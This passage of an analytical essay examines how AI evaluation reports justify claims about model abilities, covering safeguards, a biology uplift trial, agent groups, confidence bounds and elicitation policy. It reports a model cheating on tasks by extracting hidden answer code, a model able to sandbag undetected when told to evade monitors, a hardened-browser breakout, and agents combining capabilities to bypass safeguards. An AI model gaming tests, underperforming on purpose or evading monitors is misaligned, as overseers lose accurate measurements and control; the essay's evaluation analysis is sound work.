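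A reader therefore needs to know which safeguards were on during a test. When OpenAI tested whether models overstep their permitted scope, it ran GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" but didn't specify whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were on. If they were, the test compared one model alone with another model plus its safeguards.

Someone might object that only the deployed system matters, because nobody outside the developer uses the weights alone. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it recommends relying on tests that use the same settings as its products. The argument doesn't always favour the developer or the critic. It supports the higher score on ARC-AGI-3, but it supports the lower one for harmful requests because the product has filters.

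The objection is right when the public can use a model only through a service and its weights stay secret. The public's abilities then depend on the product, so an evaluator should test it with its filters on, using the best prompts that users are likely to find. Testing the unfiltered model would overstate the danger, though it would show how much safety depends on the filters.

If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the objection fails, because anyone who has the weights can remove the filters, use another harness and train the model further. A test of the product could then badly understate what they can do with the model. The same is true of the developer's staff if they use the model without filters. A test result for a product also holds only until the developer changes a setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when researchers changed two settings.

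### What a person can do with the model

Harding and Sharadin distinguish "The model can create malware" from "Inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model". A model that can't write a complete working program might still explain enough for a beginner to finish one. Conversely, a model that could provide the combination to a safe doesn't help someone who never thinks to ask for it.

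The distinction between a model and its users affects how evaluators choose prompts. Percy Liang and colleagues used the same prompting strategy for every model they tested with HELM, their set of benchmarks, partly because they regarded prompts as user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that evaluators should keep claims about models separate from claims about users. A prompt that no ordinary user would write can still show what a model can do.

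A person who succeeds with a model's help might have succeeded without it, so researchers need a comparison group to measure how much difference the model makes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

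The main measure was whether people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless test virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference was not statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

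The trial had little power to detect a difference because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did tend to get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

These results don't rule out that the models can guide someone through the work. A participant could have failed because she asked the wrong question, didn't notice a wrong answer, or understood the instructions but lacked the manual skill. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, but they were responding to novices' prompts, and 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for them to analyse. Harding and Sharadin's analysis requires the models to succeed reliably under only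 one set of background conditions, and the trial didn't search for one.

The four successes also do not show that the models had the ability, because five people succeeded without any model. Even if the models had helped a lot, people and models would have achieved the result together, and the people did all the physical work.

The trial is better evidence than a benchmark score about what a novice could do with a model in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about newer models or more practised users. Hong and colleagues warn that it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a novice working alone would have to do.

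### Groups of agents

A person using a model is a small group, and groups of AI systems raise the same question about where the system ends. Suppose a safe has two keypads, one for each digit of the code, and opens only if both digits are right at the same moment. Two systems know that the code is 37, but each can reach only one keypad. Neither can guarantee alone that the safe will open, because the other might enter a wrong digit, but together they can.

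*A Logic of Inability* (2026) proves that inabilities don't combine the way abilities do. If one coalition can ensure φ and another, with no members in common, can ensure ψ, the two together can ensure both, because each can do its part whatever the other does. But finding that neither of two systems can open a safe when tested separately doesn't show that the pair can't. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a more worrying example, in which agents combine individually harmless capabilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

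The members may also need to coordinate. In *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025), a group can achieve a goal if each member has a strategy, the strategies together achieve the goal, and the members can set them up by communicating. Suppose the safe instead opens whenever the two digits are the same. Any of ten pairs will work, but two systems that can't communicate and choose at random will match only 10% of the time. Cutting the connection wouldn't protect the safe from two copies of one model with the same prompt and no randomness in their sampling, because they would choose the same digit every time.

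It is less clear whose ability this is. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) considers the principle that a larger group keeps the abilities of any smaller group within it, and finds it reasonable in some circumstances. By that principle, a group made up of the two systems and an idle bystander can also open the safe. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018) excludes the bystander by defining a joint capability as one that a group has and no smaller group within it has. More than one group can still meet this definition. If any two of three systems could open the safe, each of the three pairs would have the joint capability.

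The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves abilities for agents, so on its view a pair of systems has the ability to open a safe only if the pair is itself an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on the work of Christian List and Philip Pettit to suggest that some groups could be agents, such as a fully automated corporation with aims distinct from those of its members. Two systems that cooperate once hardly qualify. Someone who follows the encyclopedia can still say that each system is able to open the safe with the other's help, which gives the safe's owner the same warning as saying that the pair can open it.

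When the members are copies of one model, an evaluator can describe them either as a group or as a single model that its harness calls many times. *From AGI to ASI* calls it an open question whether such copies gain anything from working together. To test whether they do, an evaluator should compare the team with the same number of separate attempts, because extra attempts alone can greatly raise the chance of at least one success.

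## How evaluation reports say what a model can and cannot do

Evaluation reports seldom name a view of ability, but their wording usually implies one. Readers of "The model completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts" must decide for themselves whether three successes amount to an ability. "The model has a 50% time horizon of five hours" makes a success rate part of the claim, as the success view does. "We cannot rule out that the model has this capability" describes the evaluators' evidence. "The model does not reach the threshold" means that the model lacks an ability defined in another document.

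### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

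On the permissive view, any one of the three successes shows that the model can carry out the attack. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because a model with a 50% chance of getting each step right would finish all 32 about once in four billion attempts.

The success view needs more evidence. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% (Clopper–Pearson method). So if "can" requires success at least half the time, three successes in ten don't establish whether the model can do the task. The whole interval would lie above 50% only if the model had succeeded at least nine times.

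The institute concludes that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has gained access to the network. The words "at least" are justified because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and the model was still improving at that limit. The rest of the sentence reflects the test conditions, in which evaluators told the model to attack and gave it network access, nobody defended the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore says it can't be sure that the model could attack well-defended systems.

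Even this careful sentence is broader than the test. All ten attempts targeted the same simulated network, so the range of 7% to 65% applies only to further attempts at that network. Success rates could vary greatly among weakly defended companies.

### When no attempt succeeds

Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the institute notes that the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking such equipment. The institute reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so the claim "Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower" became misleading even though the model's name hadn't changed. The later version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts,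 compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, though that improvement on its own could be chance. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, a gap this large would appear about 37% of the time.

On many views, a model can do a task if it succeeds under one suitable set of conditions, so an evaluator who reports that it cannot has to rule out success under every such set. The two claims therefore need different evidence. To support "can", she has to show that the model succeeded without copying the answer or benefiting from a scoring error. She needs many failures to support "cannot", and they should come from varied conditions that include the best prompts and tools she can find.

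Failures are slow to add up to strong evidence even when the conditions stay the same. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on the success rate of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on a model's success rate is 26% after 10 attempts and 3% after 100. To bring the bound below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs 2,995 attempts without a success. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could use about 300 billion tokens.

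The system that gets one guess at a safe before it locks for good has a success rate of 1%. Suppose an evaluator tests it on 100 such safes, each with its own random code. There is about a 37% chance that it will open none of them, in which case she will report an upper bound of 3% on its success rate. Her report will be correct, but a thief who uses the same system on another 100 safes has a 63% chance of opening at least one.

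Negative claims can be easier to support than positive ones when the threshold for ability is high. If ability requires success at least half the time, ten failures in ten attempts are strong evidence that the model lacks the ability under those conditions, but three successes in ten don't show whether it has the ability. Negative claims are hardest to support when even a low success rate matters, such as when an attacker can keep trying.

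Safety claims are often negative claims too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks would succeed is about 88%. OpenAI later added to its discussion of alignment tests that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

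Failures are also weak evidence of inability if the model wasn't trying. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra would do so without being told to, but it does mean that evaluators can't conclude a model was doing its best just because monitors found nothing wrong.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

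The success condition can change a claim as much as the number of attempts can. In June 2026, METR (2026) calculated three 50% time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs because the model often cheated. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

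| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Outcome credited to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Solving the task without cheating |
| Run dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Solving the task, considering only runs without detected cheating |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Getting a passing result by any means |

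A model's reported success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. It succeeds without cheating in 20 runs, fails without cheating in 30 and gets a passing result by cheating in 50. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

The lowest figure mixes ability with propensity, since the model might have solved some of the tasks if it hadn't cheated. It is still useful to a customer who wants to know how often the model will do a job properly when left to itself. Dropping the cheating runs leaves a sample that is not random, which is also a weakness of Harding and Sharadin's protocol. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time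 work.

The highest figure mostly reflects a different ability. A customer has little use for a program that passes its tests only because the model found out what they were. But someone who wants to know whether the model can get around restrictions should take the cheating seriously. Suppose a system is told to use only a safe's keypad, but it opens the safe by reading the code from the lock's memory. It has shown that it can open the safe, though not that it can find the code by trying combinations.

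METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but the argument would fail if a model improved suddenly, and the company under evaluation supplied part of the evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

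### "Cannot rule out" and "threshold not reached"

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

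Evaluators can truthfully say "We cannot rule it out" whether they think there is a 5% or a 95% chance that the model has the ability, and so can someone who has run no tests. The announcement was more informative than the phrase alone, because OpenAI said that strong results had prompted it, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with "meets". Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened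 operating system from an ordinary account.

These successes are good evidence that Astra can attack some well-protected systems, but the definition requires flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" systems. OpenAI describes only a few in its announcement, so readers have to take part of the claim on trust. The summary is also looser than the definition, because "without a person guiding each step" would allow a person to guide some steps. Neither post specifies what success rate, number of attempts or budget would count as reaching the threshold.

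The summary adds the phrase "with the right tools and access", so its claim is about what the weights can do in a suitable harness, not about the product most customers use. OpenAI likewise notes that its published cyber results come from a special access programme, not from the default settings.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model doesn't cross its threshold for automated AI research and development. Anthropic's reasons are that the model is not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it doesn't cross the company's threshold for dramatically accelerating progress. The formula for repeated failures is little help here, because doing the work of a research staff is not a single task that a model passes or fails, so the claim depends heavily on judgement.

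*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, argues that this judgement has become harder to check. It says that benchmarks no longer gave a clear negative result, and that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions. One experimental harness had produced a 427-fold speedup on a task whose threshold was 100-fold. A staff survey can be informative because staff see the model working every day, but outsiders can't repeat it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of a related Anthropic risk report, lists public evidence and a supplement that Anthropic did not publish, which includes results from monitoring inside the company for signs of faster research.

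Some negative claims compare a model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. This is easier to test than an absolute claim, because evaluators can run both models on the same tasks. But it is reassuring only if the earlier model was below the threshold. If the evaluators underestimated that model, they may have underestimated the new one too.

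### What policy requires of elicitation

The European Commission describes its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models who sign the Code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to minimise the risk that evaluators underestimate a model or that it deceives them. The suggested methods include more computing time, better tools and fine-tuning.

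The Code requires developers at least to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the expected use of the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools. The Code doesn't refer to a "realistic" misuser or to the amount of effort such a person would make. Developers write the risk scenarios themselves, so a developer that considers only amateurs has a lower standard to meet than one that considers a well-funded criminal group.

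The Code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities for four kinds of risk, including cyber attacks and loss of human control. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these levels, so every developer that follows the Code has to make some negative claims. When developers decide whether the risks are acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation.

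The developer must also explain to the European AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities and scored each evaluation, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples are too few to reliably reveal an occasional problem. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random samples would include no cheating 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

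The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with these requirements. The practices it records include flexible token limits and "pass@5" scores, which count a question as solved if any of five attempts is right. A model that is right 20% of the time on each question would score about 67% on pass@5. Pass@5 is a sensible way to estimate what a persistent user could get from the model, but a report that uses it has to state that the score allows five attempts.

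METR (2024) gives more practical instructions in its elicitation guidelines. The aim is to measure what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without requiring the evaluator to carry out all of that work. She starts with basic elicitation and then sorts the remaining failures:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works across nearly all tasks. Examples are refusals, software bugs and not knowing how the tools work.
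- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as poor reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, for example.

The evaluator corrects spurious failures even in the final test. She tries to fix real failures on practice tasks, but counts any that still occur in the final test as failures. So she may explain how the safe's keypad works, since that is general help with the tools, but may not reveal that the code is 37, because lacking a key fact about a particular task is a real failure.

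At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR accepts that evaluators can't rule out every improvement, since another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works. METR also calls its guidelines informed guesses. When it wrote them, it had not yet tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expects.

A developer's own framework determines what the developer must do in response to a claim about a model's abilities. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Astra even when only OpenAI staff use it, because of the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously.

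### Precaution and overstatement

The case for precautionary claims is that wrongly clearing a dangerous model can do more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one. Suppose it would do 20 times as much. Restricting a model is then better whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. Evaluations also have limited time and tokens, so they tend to miss some of what a model can do. Because of the precautionary announcement about Astra, OpenAI had stricter controls in place for 25 days before it had enough evidence to say that the model met the threshold. One such case doesn't show how often these warnings are right.

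Precautionary scoring can also overstate a model's ability. METR's guidelines let an evaluator fix a spurious failure and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks and fails another 30 because of a bug. Counting those 30 as successes gives a score of 50%. If the evaluator instead fixed the bug and the model solved 12 of the 30, its score would be 32%. The guidelines are stricter about removing successes. They require specific evidence that the model memorised a solution before an evaluator can exclude a high score, partly because a developer could otherwise explain away unwelcome results.

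Overstating a model's abilities also harms users. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. METR (2024) accordingly tries to avoid being overly conservative in the evaluation protocol it published with its guidelines.

Precaution seems more appropriate in decisions than in measurements. OpenAI says it "treated" a model released in February as having High cyber capability, and Anthropic says it treats Claude Opus 5 as having a certain level of ability related to chemical and biological weapons. Readers can tell from the word "treat" that the company has made a decision, which may be right even if the model lacks the ability. But the company should also publish its best estimate of what the model can do, because readers can't tell from "cannot rule out" whether the possibility is remote or likely.

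To check a claim about ability, a reader needs the following information:

| What the report must state | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The version of the model, its harness and which safeguards were on | To know which system the claim is about |
| The success condition, including the treatment of cheating | To know which outcome the model gets credit for |
| The number of attempts and successes on each task, with the budget for each attempt | To calculate the range of success rates that fit the result |
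| The elicitation methods, and whose skill and resources they match | To judge whether someone else could get more from the model |
| The threshold, including the success rate it requires | To decide whether the result supports "can", "cannot" or neither |
| Sample transcripts, including failures | To see whether successes were sound and whether the model was trying |
| Any evidence the report withholds, and who could change the text | To know how much of the claim rests on trust |
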